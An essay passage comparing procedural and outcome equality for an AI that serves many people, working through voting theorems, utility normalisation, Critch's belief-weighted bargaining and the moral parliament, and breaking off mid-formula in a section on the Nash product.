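# Procedural equality and outcome equality in an AI that acts for many people

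## The two designs and a three-person case

Procedural equality and outcome equality are two standards for an AI that acts for many people who disagree. Under procedural equality, each person has the same influence over the AI's decisions, whatever the results. Under outcome equality, the AI aims for results that are equally good for each person, even if some people had more influence over its decisions. Both treat people as equals. The choice between them matters most if one AI, or one connected system of AIs, becomes powerful enough to settle much of how everybody lives, because people who dislike its decisions would then have no other system to turn to.

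Procedural equality and outcome equality conflict because people differ. Manski's *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives a medical example. When some groups of patients respond better to a treatment than others, doctors can equalise the groups' treatment rates or their cure rates, but not both. An AI that divides its effort among people with different wants and needs is in much the same position.

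### Utility, comparison and improvement

Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is for a person, or how strongly the person wants it. The two can differ, since people sometimes strongly want what is bad for them. When the outcome is uncertain, economists calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

An interpersonal comparison is a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Outcome equality requires such comparisons, because nobody can check that two people are doing equally well without a scale that covers both. People have long disputed whether such a scale exists. Manski quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense, because each is a quantity in one person's mind. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023),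 in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, grant that comparing the strength of people's preferences is hotly contested. But they see no problem in principle with comparing how good a prospect is for different people, because that depends on measurable facts about the people and the prospect. So Arrow's doubt is a bigger problem for an AI that tries to equalise how satisfied people's wishes are than for one that tries to equalise, say, their health.

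A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It requires no interpersonal comparison, which is why almost everyone in this literature accepts it as a minimum. An arrangement is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is available. But there can be many efficient arrangements, each better for somebody and worse for somebody else.

An AI that acts for many people could count the wishes they have now or the ones they would have on reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI does what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. In his simplest illustration, a man asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. The AI acts only where extrapolated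 wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki article, gives the example that if nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but opinion on pizza toppings stayed divided, the AI should prevent the first and not intervene on toppings. Agreement depends on how strong and settled wishes are as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one of 60%. CEV therefore fits neither design neatly, because it includes everyone's wishes but gives more weight on each matter to the people who care more about it.

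### Rawls on fair procedures

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) classified procedures by how they relate to a just result, and his classification shows where the two designs differ.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is certain to reach it. Rawls's example is a cake that several people should share equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece, so he cuts equal slices to get the largest piece he can. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure is certain to reach it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but a court that follows every rule will still sometimes convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and any result is fair if it comes from following a fair procedure. If people freely make a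 series of bets with zero expected gain and nobody cheats, any final distribution of the cash is fair.

Rawls held that pure procedural justice requires people to actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of cash could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

An AI that aims at equal outcomes has a standard, equal utilities, that is independent of its procedures. Votes, surveys and negotiations are tools for meeting that standard, as the rules of evidence are tools for finding out who is guilty, and the AI's designers would have reason to replace any of them with something that worked better. If the AI could work out the equal result without asking anyone, the standard itself would give it no reason to ask. Whether this is perfect or imperfect procedural justice depends on how well the AI can measure utility, and it is probably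 imperfect.

Equal influence is closest to pure procedural justice, because the only test of the AI's conduct is whether everyone had the same say, with no separate list of correct decisions to check it against. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, name Rawls's pure procedural justice as the inspiration for their definition of equal voice. The match is not exact, since Rawls also required fair background conditions and trusted the procedure only so long as its results stayed within a certain range. He also held that a procedure makes its result fair only if it is actually carried out. If an AI predicts how people would vote and acts on the prediction without holding the vote, then on Rawls's account its action does not gain the fairness that the vote would have provided.

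### Two people want A, one wants B

The smallest case in which the designs differ has three people and two options. Two people want option A and the third wants option B. Each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite option and 0 from the other. Caiata and colleagues use this case to illustrate their definitions.

Suppose the AI may mix the options, choosing A for a share *p* of the time (or with probability *p*) and B otherwise. The two people who want A then each have a utility of *p*, and the third has 1 − *p*.

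In a majority vote, A wins two to one and takes everything, so *p* = 1. Maximizing the unweighted sum of utilities gives the same result, because the sum is *p* + *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, which is largest when *p* = 1.

If each person gets a third of the time to spend as they like, two people spend their thirds on A and one spends a third on B. A gets two thirds of the time, B gets one third, and the utilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

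Equal outcomes require that *p* equal 1 − *p*, so each option gets one half and everyone has a utility of 1/2. (Maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person is best off, gives the same answer here.)

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or largest unweighted sum | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Equal shares of time or probability | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/3 |
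| Equal outcomes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 |

The Pareto test cannot choose among these rows, because every move from one to another helps somebody at somebody else's expense.

Procedural equality can mean more than one thing. A majority vote gives each person one vote, while equal shares give each person a third of the decision. Both are equal influence in an ordinary sense, but they lead to very different lives for the third person. The unweighted sum is a standard for outcomes that counts everyone's utility alike, but maximizing the total doesn't require equal outcomes.

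Equal outcomes also give people unequal influence here. The policy spends half its time on B because of one person and half on A because of two, so each of those two accounts for a quarter. The third person's wish therefore moves the policy twice as much as either of the others'. Caiata and colleagues turn this departure from equal voice into a formal score.

The gap widens when the majority is larger. If 99 people want A and one wants B, a majority vote still gives A everything, equal shares give B one hundredth, and equal outcomes still give B half. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies rules of both sorts for dividing time, money or probability among public options. It starts from the idea that each of *n* people "owns" a 1/*n* share of the decision and can use it for an option that he or she likes. It contrasts this with an egalitarian rule, which first raises the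 lowest utility as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Under the egalitarian rule, a group of people with identical wishes counts as one person, so anyone who shares their preferences with somebody else could abstain without changing the result. Aziz and colleagues find that sensible for a club that must offer its members important training, but they think that when a city divides a budget among public projects, the number of people who want each project should count.

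The example so far assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for each person. Suppose the third person gets only 1/2 from B and everything else stays the same. Equal outcomes now require *p* to equal half of 1 − *p*, which gives A one third, B two thirds, and everyone a utility of 1/3. B's share rises because its only supporter enjoys it less. Equal shares still give A two thirds, because they depend only on which option each person likes best. An AI built for equal outcomes therefore has to compare people's utilities correctly before it can act.

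In the two-option case, each person's utility happens to equal the time that goes to his or her favourite, so influence and benefit look like the same quantity. With a third option, they can differ. Caiata and colleagues imagine two children who both rank the front seat of a car first, the back right second and the back left third. One child always sits at the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. By some measures of outcome the children do equally well, yet only one ever sits in front. Caiata and colleagues therefore track utility separately from each person's decision share, which is the probability that a policy gives to that person's favourite options.

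### Equal chances and equal results

"One half each" is ambiguous. The AI could flip a coin once and settle on A or B, or it could give each option half of the time. Aziz (2020) points out in *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation* that randomising, sharing time and alternating over many occasions are mathematically equivalent ways of being fair to two people with opposite wishes. Everyone's expected utility is 1/2 either way, but after a single coin flip somebody has 1 and somebody else has 0. The flip gives equal chances beforehand (*ex ante*) and unequal results afterwards (*ex post*). Dividing the time makes both the chances and the results equal, if the options can be divided and half the time brings half the good.

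Whoever writes the AI's objective must decide which of the two it measures. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a study of where to place a shared facility, distinguishes the largest expected cost that any person faces from the expected size of the largest cost. The same distinction applies to gains in the three-person case. With one coin flip, the lowest expected utility is 1/2, but the expected utility of whoever turns out worst off is 0, because somebody always gets nothing. With divided time, both figures are 1/2. Caiata and colleagues define equal outcomes by expected rewards, so a single flip would satisfy their formula but not the stricter form of outcome equality, which requires results that are equally good for each person.

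*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) includes a proof that expected total utility is the same whether it is calculated before or after the draw, so comparing totals doesn't distinguish the two designs. Fairness, however, can depend on when it is judged. In one of the paper's examples, an allocation leaves nobody envious in expectation but has less than a 1% chance of leaving nobody envious after the draw.

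Sometimes equal chances are all that anyone can offer. Bradley and Stefánsson describe two patients with an equal claim to a single kidney, a version of a case that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Many people judge it better to draw lots than to hand the kidney to one of them, although one patient goes without either way. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, says the draw appeals because an equal chance serves as a surrogate for the equal claim, which the good itself cannot satisfy. This judgment conflicts with the principle that two choices are equally good if their results are equally good however the uncertainty resolves. A common reply is to include the fairness of the draw in the description of the result, so that receiving a kidney by lot and receiving it by favour become different outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson think this reply has some merit but leaves open exactly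 how to redescribe the outcomes. Either way, a person who prefers the draw cares about how the patient got the kidney as well as about who has it.

Real societies use both standards. Manski observes that democracies usually insist on equal treatment after the fact. For example, people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same tax, and a law that gave them equal chances of different tax bills would look bizarre. Yet Americans have accepted random jury calls, random tax audits and the Vietnam draft lottery, which treat people equally only before the draw.

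The gap narrows when the AI makes the same decision many times. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) defends fairness in expectation partly on the ground that a single decision can be seen as one that people make repeatedly. If the AI flips a fresh coin on each of a hundred days, A's share will be between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. If the AI makes a choice only once and cannot undo it, no later flips can even out the result. Aziz also notes that many people dislike settling important matters by coin toss.

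Designers can give people equal influence over an AI in several ways. They can give everyone one vote, or give everyone's preferences the same weight in a sum. They can set up a moral parliament, in which delegates bargain and then vote. They can give each person a veto, either over any option or only over options that concern that person. Or they can give each person an equal share of resources, computing power or AI effort to use as they wish. For equal outcomes, designers instead give the AI the objective that everyone fare equally well, and it looks for the policy that comes closest.

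## Equal votes and equally weighted preferences

One person, one vote is the most familiar way to give people equal influence, and for a choice between two options it has a strong mathematical defence. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must return a result, even if it is a tie, however people vote. It must treat voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. It must treat the options alike, so that if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too. And if an option is tied or ahead and one more person moves towards it, that option must win. Anyone who wants equal votes on a yes-or-no question but rejects majority rule has to give up one of these conditions. A two-thirds requirement, for example, makes it harder for a proposal to pass than to fail, so it doesn't treat the options alike.

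An AI that can rearrange much of the world will rarely face only two options, and with three, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another. Changing the voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and also meet three modest-looking conditions: if everyone ranks A above B, the group must too; the group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking may always prevail.

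Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and an AI may need only to choose one option, but such choices invite tactical voting. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes a voter whose favourite has no chance while two other options are tied for the lead. The voter does better by backing the more tolerable of the two leaders than by voting honestly. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misstating their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to such rules when there are at least three options and chance plays no part. As *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) states it, every strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal rule is a dictatorship, which gives one person all the influence over the outcome.

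Allowing chance makes an equal procedure possible. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn people's rankings into probabilities. He called a rule unilateral if only one person can affect the result, and duple if only two fixed options can ever win. *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) states his result plainly: every strategy-proof rule is a lottery, with odds fixed in advance, among rules of these kinds. For example, the AI could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. That is equal and strategy-proof, but if both options are bad, everybody gets something they dislike. If designers also insist that the AI never pick an option when everyone prefers some other, only random dictatorship is left, in which the AI draws one person by lot and does what that person most wants. If everyone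 has the same chance of being drawn, this procedure is equal too. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's ballot matters only if the AI draws it, and then that person gets the option they named.

In the three-person case, random dictatorship gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3, the same proportions as equal shares of time. But it is bad at compromise. Suppose three people have different favourites, each worth 1 to the person who wants it and 0 to the others, and a fourth option is worth 0.9 to everybody. Random dictatorship never picks the fourth option, so each person's expected value is 1/3, when they could have had 0.9. Asking people to report how strongly they want each option doesn't help, because the economist Aanund Hylland showed that Gibbard's result still holds for such ballots.

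Random dictatorship also runs into difficulty when people are indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* proves that no extension of the rule to such cases is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness. Most people would probably be indifferent among a great many of the things a powerful AI could do, so the problem would likely be common.

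### A united 51%

Thomas Cederborg, a researcher who writes about what a powerful AI should aim at, describes a population in which a united 51% would mildly prefer that the other 49% come to harm. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If 51% of voters share a first choice, that option wins every contest at least 51 to 49, so any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must elect it. Voting theorists often recommend rules because they have this property. The result is the same even if each of the 51% barely cares about the harm and each of the 49% stands to lose everything.

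May's theorem implies that if the only options are to harm the 49% or to leave them alone, every rule that meets its conditions leads to the harm. A designer who wants to protect the minority has to give up the equal treatment of options, as a bill of rights does when it excludes some options from the vote. Random dictatorship is only slightly better than majority rule, since it leads to the harm with a probability of 51%.

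Majorities have often persecuted minorities, but in ordinary politics harming nearly half of a population is difficult and risky. The 49% can strike, emigrate, hide or fight. The majority depends on their work and their taxes. Soldiers and officials have to carry out the policy, and many of them have friends or relatives on the other side. Coalitions also shift, so members of today's majority have reason to worry about what a future majority might do to them. A mild preference is rarely strong enough to outweigh these problems. If an AI needs no human helpers and nobody can resist it, the problems mostly disappear, and a mild preference is enough. The majority doesn't have to bargain either, because it can vote for the harm along with everything else it wants.

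The difficulty remains even if the 51% don't share a first choice out of everything an AI could do, and it may seem unlikely that they would. For any harmless plan, the AI could also offer the same plan with the harm added, and the 51% would prefer that version. So no harmless plan can be a Condorcet winner, however much the majority disagrees about everything else. There may be no Condorcet winner at all, in which case the result depends on how the voting rule handles cycles. Some of the 51% might lose the hostile wish on reflection, though, which is part of the hope behind CEV.

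### Adding up preferences

An AI that adds up utilities can account for how weakly the majority wants something. If harming a minority of 49 people would lower each one's utility by 1 and raise that of each of the other 51 people by 0.01, total utility would fall by 48.49, so the AI would not harm the minority.

A theorem also supports using sums. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, summarise the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that the only way to combine individual preferences into a social preference with certain desirable properties is to take a weighted average of people's utilities. The main properties are that the group maximises expected utility, as each of its members does, and that it never goes against a unanimous preference. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey object, as a supporter of outcome equality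 would, that welfare analysis on this basis may overlook how benefits are distributed.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. If utility only represents a person's preferences, it has no natural unit. A scale from 0 to 1 and a scale from 0 to 1,000 can describe the same preferences, but in a plain sum the person with the longer scale has a thousand times the influence. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until we choose a normalisation, a way of rescaling everyone's utilities to a common scale.

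Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. Variance normalisation instead gives everyone's utilities the same spread. If a person's utilities over *n* options are *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, with mean *μ*, the variance *σ*² is the average of (*u*ᵢ − *μ*)². The AI replaces each utility with (*u*ᵢ − *μ*)/*σ*, which is how many standard deviations the option is above or below the person's mean.

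MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for normalizing by variance because it gives everyone an equal say. Most of their discussion concerns a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they mean the argument to apply to comparisons between people too. They worry that a theory on which everything is enormously important, or a person who sees everything that way, would dominate every decision. Some people think a fair procedure should give such demands less weight even if the stakes really are that high for the person.

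Range normalisation can leave some views with far more influence than others. In one example, Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the absolutist scale as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. So Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Likewise, among people, somebody who sorts all options into fine and forbidden would have far more influence on everyday decisions than somebody whose scale includes a few remote extremes.

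MacAskill and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for equalising variance. One treats a person who is indifferent among all options as having no say, and measures everyone else's say by how far their utilities are from indifference. With two options, a person who rates them −4 and 1 is five times as far from indifference as a person who rates them 3 and 4. If distance is measured in a straight line, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. Other measures of distance favour other methods. For example, using the largest gap on any single option favours range normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

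Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power. They consider how likely a tiny bit of extra weight on one person's preferences is to change the decision. For any pair of options, the chance of a switch is proportional to the gap between them on that person's scale. The switch benefits that person by the size of the gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs is twice the variance, so equalising the expected benefit of extra weight means equalising variance. Equalising only the chance of a switch means equalising the average gap, which they call mean absolute difference. The proof assumes near-total ignorance about what everyone else wants. Real preferences are correlated, so someone with unusual tastes could have the same variance as everybody else and almost never get their way.

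These methods also depend on which options go into the calculation. If the AI normalises afresh for each decision, then with only two options, each person's preferred option gets the same score, so the sum becomes a head count and the united 51% wins again. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every method that normalises afresh can also lead to cycles like the one among A, B and C. They prefer to normalise once, across all the decisions that might come up, weighted by how probable each option was at the outset. That preserves the difference between mild and strong wishes, but somebody has to supply the list of possible options and their probabilities.

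### The person who wants exactly one thing

Cederborg objects that variance normalisation can hand the whole decision to one person. If someone values exactly one of *n* equally weighted options at 1 and all the others at 0, the standard deviation is √(*n* − 1)/*n*. After normalisation, the gap between the favourite and every other option is *n*/√(*n* − 1), which is about √*n* when *n* is large. If someone instead values half of the options at 1 and the rest at 0, the standard deviation is 1/2, so the normalised gap between a liked and a disliked option is only 2.

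Suppose *m* people of the second kind dislike the one option that the first person wants. If the AI chooses it over something they all like, together they lose 2*m* and the first person gains about √*n*. The first person therefore gets their way once √*n* exceeds 2*m*, or *n* exceeds about 4*m*². That takes about 40,000 options against a hundred opponents and about 2.6 × 10²⁰ against eight billion. Just 68 independent yes-or-no decisions produce more combinations than that.

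The other methods that MacAskill and colleagues consider promising do worse in this case. One of them, MADAM, equalises the average distance from a person's median option.

| Normalisation | Gap for the person who wants one option | Gap for a person who likes half | Options needed to outweigh *m* opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| Variance | about √*n* | 2 | about 4*m*² |
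| Mean absolute difference | about *n*/2 | 2 | about 4*m* |
| MADAM | about *n* | 2 | about 2*m* |

Supporters of variance could reply that the single-minded person has this influence only by giving up any say about everything else. That seems fair over many small decisions, since the one option would hardly ever come up. But an AI that settles the future in one decision chooses among all the options at once, so the single-minded person never faces the other decisions in which they would have no say. An opponent who finds that one option uniquely terrible also has a gap of about √*n*, but a powerful AI could do very many terrible things, and a person who dreads a large fraction of them cannot have a huge gap on each.

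Range normalisation avoids this problem but has Sophie's instead. So neither method gives people an equal say in every population, and designers would need to know roughly what people want to tell which failure is more likely.

### Misreporting

Few people value only one option, but variance normalisation would give many people a reason to claim they do. A person who likes half of the options could report caring about only one of them and raise the gap on that option from 2 to about √*n*. Under range normalisation, people can often do best by marking every tolerable option 1 and everything else 0, which hides how much more they like some options than others, although the sum is meant to measure this.

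No choice of scale removes the problem of strategic misreporting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that this result applies whether voters grade or rank the options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about the work on variance, states that no normalisation that leads to Pareto outcomes is immune to lying unless one party is a dictator.

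An AI might infer what people want from their behaviour instead of holding a vote. People would then have a reason to change their behaviour, or other people's values, to influence the AI. Baum defines manipulation as anything that shifts society's aggregate values in a direction the manipulator likes, and his examples run from loaded questions to forced assimilation and killing. If the AI follows the values of everyone now alive, killing people who disagree shifts the aggregate by removing their values from it. Some manipulation in this sense is harmless or good, such as teaching ethics. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulation from bad, and cannot derive it from aggregate values, because manipulation changes those values. An AI with perfect insight into everyone's mind would put an end to lying, but its designers would still need that standard.

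### Equality of power

Variance normalisation depends only on a person's own preferences, whereas Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, start from a person's effect on others. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that equal resources should be devoted to each person's life, and that a resource is measured by how much it matters to others. Immorlica and colleagues extend this to public decisions, where everybody lives with the same result. They define a person's power as the loss he or she imposes on everyone else, and equality of power as allowing everyone to impose the same loss.

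In their model, a decision is a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, such as a tax rate or a park budget. Each person has an ideal point and a weight for each issue, and loses utility in proportion to the weighted square of the distance from the ideal. Starting from a proposed decision, each person may shift it in any direction as long as the total loss to society stays within a fixed allowance, *γ*. If the proposal already maximises the total, a tiny move costs almost nothing and a move twice as long costs four times as much. The limit therefore takes the form

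*q*₁*δ*₁² + *q*₂*δ*₂² + … ≤ *γ*,

where *δ*ⱼ is the shift on issue *j* and *q*ⱼ is the total weight that society places on that issue. With *γ* = 1, *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₂ = 4, a person could move issue 1 by a full unit, or issue 2 by half a unit, or the two by 0.8 and 0.3. Issues that matter more to others are harder to move.

The procedure still needs a common scale for utilities, because it adds up different people's losses. Immorlica and colleagues choose the scale on which everyone would gain equally from a little more power. They then look for a decision that maximises total utility on that scale and at which the shifts people ask for cancel out. To find it, one would start by guessing each person's scale. On each issue, the best decision for that guess is an average of people's ideal points, weighted by their scales and by how much they care about the issue. That decision implies new scales,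 which are smaller for people who disagree with it more intensely. The scales are a solution if the decision they produce implies the same scales again.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that such a solution exists, to any desired accuracy, for a large enough population with utilities of this form. They hope that repeating the steps would find it but don't prove this, and they leave the incentive to misreport for later work. Their rule has an advantage over an earlier procedure by Hylland and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, which counted a unit of movement the same on every issue. The result of that procedure depends on the units, so measuring a tax in pence rather than pounds could change the decision, whereas under equal power *q* adjusts and the decision stays the same.

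With a single issue, the solution is the median of people's ideal points. Suppose roughly equal thirds of a population want a tax of about 0, 10 and 100. Minimizing the unscaled sum of squared losses gives the average, about 37, because people whose ideal points are further away have more influence. The common scale gives everyone equal influence, so the tax is near 10.

But a median always falls on the side of a majority. If the only issue is how badly to treat the 49%, a united 51% gets its way under equal power too. With several issues, people who care little about the harm do better to spend their power on something else, while those it threatens can spend nearly all of theirs on preventing it. This protects the minority only while the majority still wants other things. Once the majority is satisfied on every other issue, it can spend the rest of its power on the harm.

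### Equal weights that don't stay equal

The cases so far involve people who want different things but agree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how a machine should act for people who disagree about both. His answer is incompatible with giving each person's preferences a fixed weight, even if the weights are equal.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either split it or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. Both prefer this bet to the 20 they would get from splitting the cake, so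 splitting it is not Pareto optimal. Critch proves that any robot that keeps the weights on their utilities fixed gives at least one of them a lower expected utility than the bet does, by that person's own beliefs.

In general, a robot following a Pareto-optimal policy judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with a weight of 1/2 each and the robot sees red, to which Alice gave a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, so Alice counts nine times as much as Bob. Relative weights stay fixed only if people share the same beliefs, and then the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

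Small differences in foresight can produce large differences in weight. If one person gives a probability of 60% to what happens each day and another gives 50%, the first person's weight grows by a factor of 1.2 a day relative to the other's, and after a hundred days it is about 83 million times as large. Everyone started with the same weight and accepted the terms, so this may still count as equal influence *ex ante*. It is hard to call it equal afterwards, and people with poor information would be among those who lost most of their influence.

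It is doubtful whether designers should want Pareto optimality in this sense. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 from splitting the cake. Critch also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. He notes that people might misreport their beliefs as well as their wishes, and that a machine can be Pareto optimal while serving one person and ignoring the other.

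Designers could instead give the AI a single set of beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, under some minimal conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and learns from evidence in the standard way has to combine its members' values by a weighted sum and their beliefs by a weighted geometric average. With equal weights, the geometric average of Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% for red is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The figure for green is also 0.3, so after rescaling, the robot gives each colour a probability of one half. It then splits the cake whatever it sees, and Alice and Bob keep their equal weights, although both would have preferred the bet.

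## The moral parliament

Random dictatorship gives everyone the same chance of deciding, but it can miss a compromise that suits everybody. In the earlier example, three people have different favourites, and the fourth option is worth 0.9 to each of them. If they could talk before the draw, they would all promise to name that option, and it wouldn't matter whom the AI drew. A moral parliament relies on this kind of bargaining. Its delegates, one or more for each person or moral view, make deals believing that chance will decide among their votes.

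### From moral theories to people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and outlined it in a blog post in 2009. He meant it for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. In Bostrom's example, someone assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of happiness. The parliament mostly lets this person live selfishly, but the utilitarian delegates concentrate their influence on what matters most to them, so the person might give part of their income to research on existential risks. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the idea its first formal treatment.

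In January 2010 Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, proposed something similar for people in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Designers would build one AI for each person in a group, give each AI that person's utility function, and set a date on which one AI, picked at random, would take over the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate and get help enforcing their agreements. Dai thought this was fair because everybody would have the same bargaining power. If all the AIs joined one agreement, whichever AI won would carry it out, so the draw would make no difference. A reader objected that people could exaggerate. Somebody who wants 6 units of a good could build an AI that wants 12 and backs down to 6 in return for concessions on something else.

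In Arbital's article on CEV, Yudkowsky uses Bostrom's model to explain how CEV could handle disagreement. He points out that a delegate who cares a lot about one decision can use most of their limited influence on it. An animal-rights activist therefore wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. In a world with a superintelligence, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

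### Delegates, bargaining and the vote

Applied to people, Newberry and Ord's procedure gives everyone the same number of delegates. The delegates then bargain, and can trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to vote together for a compromise. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but after they vote, the AI does whatever got the most votes.

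So the procedure depends on the delegates being wrong about how the AI will use their votes. If a bloc with 51% of the votes knew it was certain to win, it would have no reason to offer anybody anything. A bloc that believes a lottery will decide has a reason to bargain even with a small minority, because the minority might win. Newberry and Ord don't actually hold the lottery, because it would sometimes pick an option that almost everybody rejects. They admit that delegates in a real parliament would notice the deception, but the designer of an imaginary one can stipulate that they don't. The deception fits CEV poorly, because CEV is based on what people would want if they knew what the AI knows, including how it will count the votes.

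Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% to a theory that only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. Pork pie is best under her most probable theory, and linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. That is a guess, since the example doesn't include utilities. It is open to doubt because the human-welfare delegates rank the curry last, and when dinner is the only decision, nobody can offer them a reason to give up a 40% chance of pork pie. The curry wins only if more than 40 of the other 60 delegates unite behind it.

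The same problem is clearer in the three-person case, where two people want A, one wants B, and there is nothing to trade. Each delegate votes for their favourite, expecting A to win with a probability of 2/3, but the AI then counts the votes and chooses A with certainty. The parliament therefore protects a minority only if the delegates reach a deal.

### Trading one issue for another

Delegates can make deals when they have several issues to settle and different priorities. Suppose 100 people must decide how to use a piece of land and whether to keep farming animals. Seventy want housing on the land, worth 9 to each of them, and want farming to continue, worth 1. The other thirty want a park on the land, worth 1 to each of them, and want farming to end, worth 9. Losing on an issue is worth 0.

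| Package | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, and farming continues | 10 | 0 |
| Housing, and farming ends | 9 | 9 |
| Park, and farming continues | 1 | 1 |
| Park, and farming ends | 0 | 10 |

If the delegates make no deal, they expect a 70% chance of the first package and a 30% chance of the last. That is worth 7 to each of the seventy and 3 to each of the thirty. Both groups do better if the thirty give up the park and the seventy give up farming. That package is worth 9 to everyone, so all 100 delegates vote for it and it wins. If the delegates had known that the majority would decide, the seventy would have won on both issues.

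This trade requires no interpersonal comparison, because the delegates only need to know which issue matters more to the people they represent. But if the seventy cared about farming as much as the thirty do, with 9 for farming and 1 for the land, the two groups' utilities would add up to 10 under every package. No deal could then help both groups, and the final vote would give the seventy everything. Vote trading therefore protects a minority only on matters that the majority cares less about than others.

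### The Nash product

Delegates could bargain in many ways, so the description so far doesn't determine what the AI will do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the delegates with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Each party *i* has a fallback *d*ᵢ, which is the utility it gets if there is no deal. The formula picks the option that maximises

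(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …,

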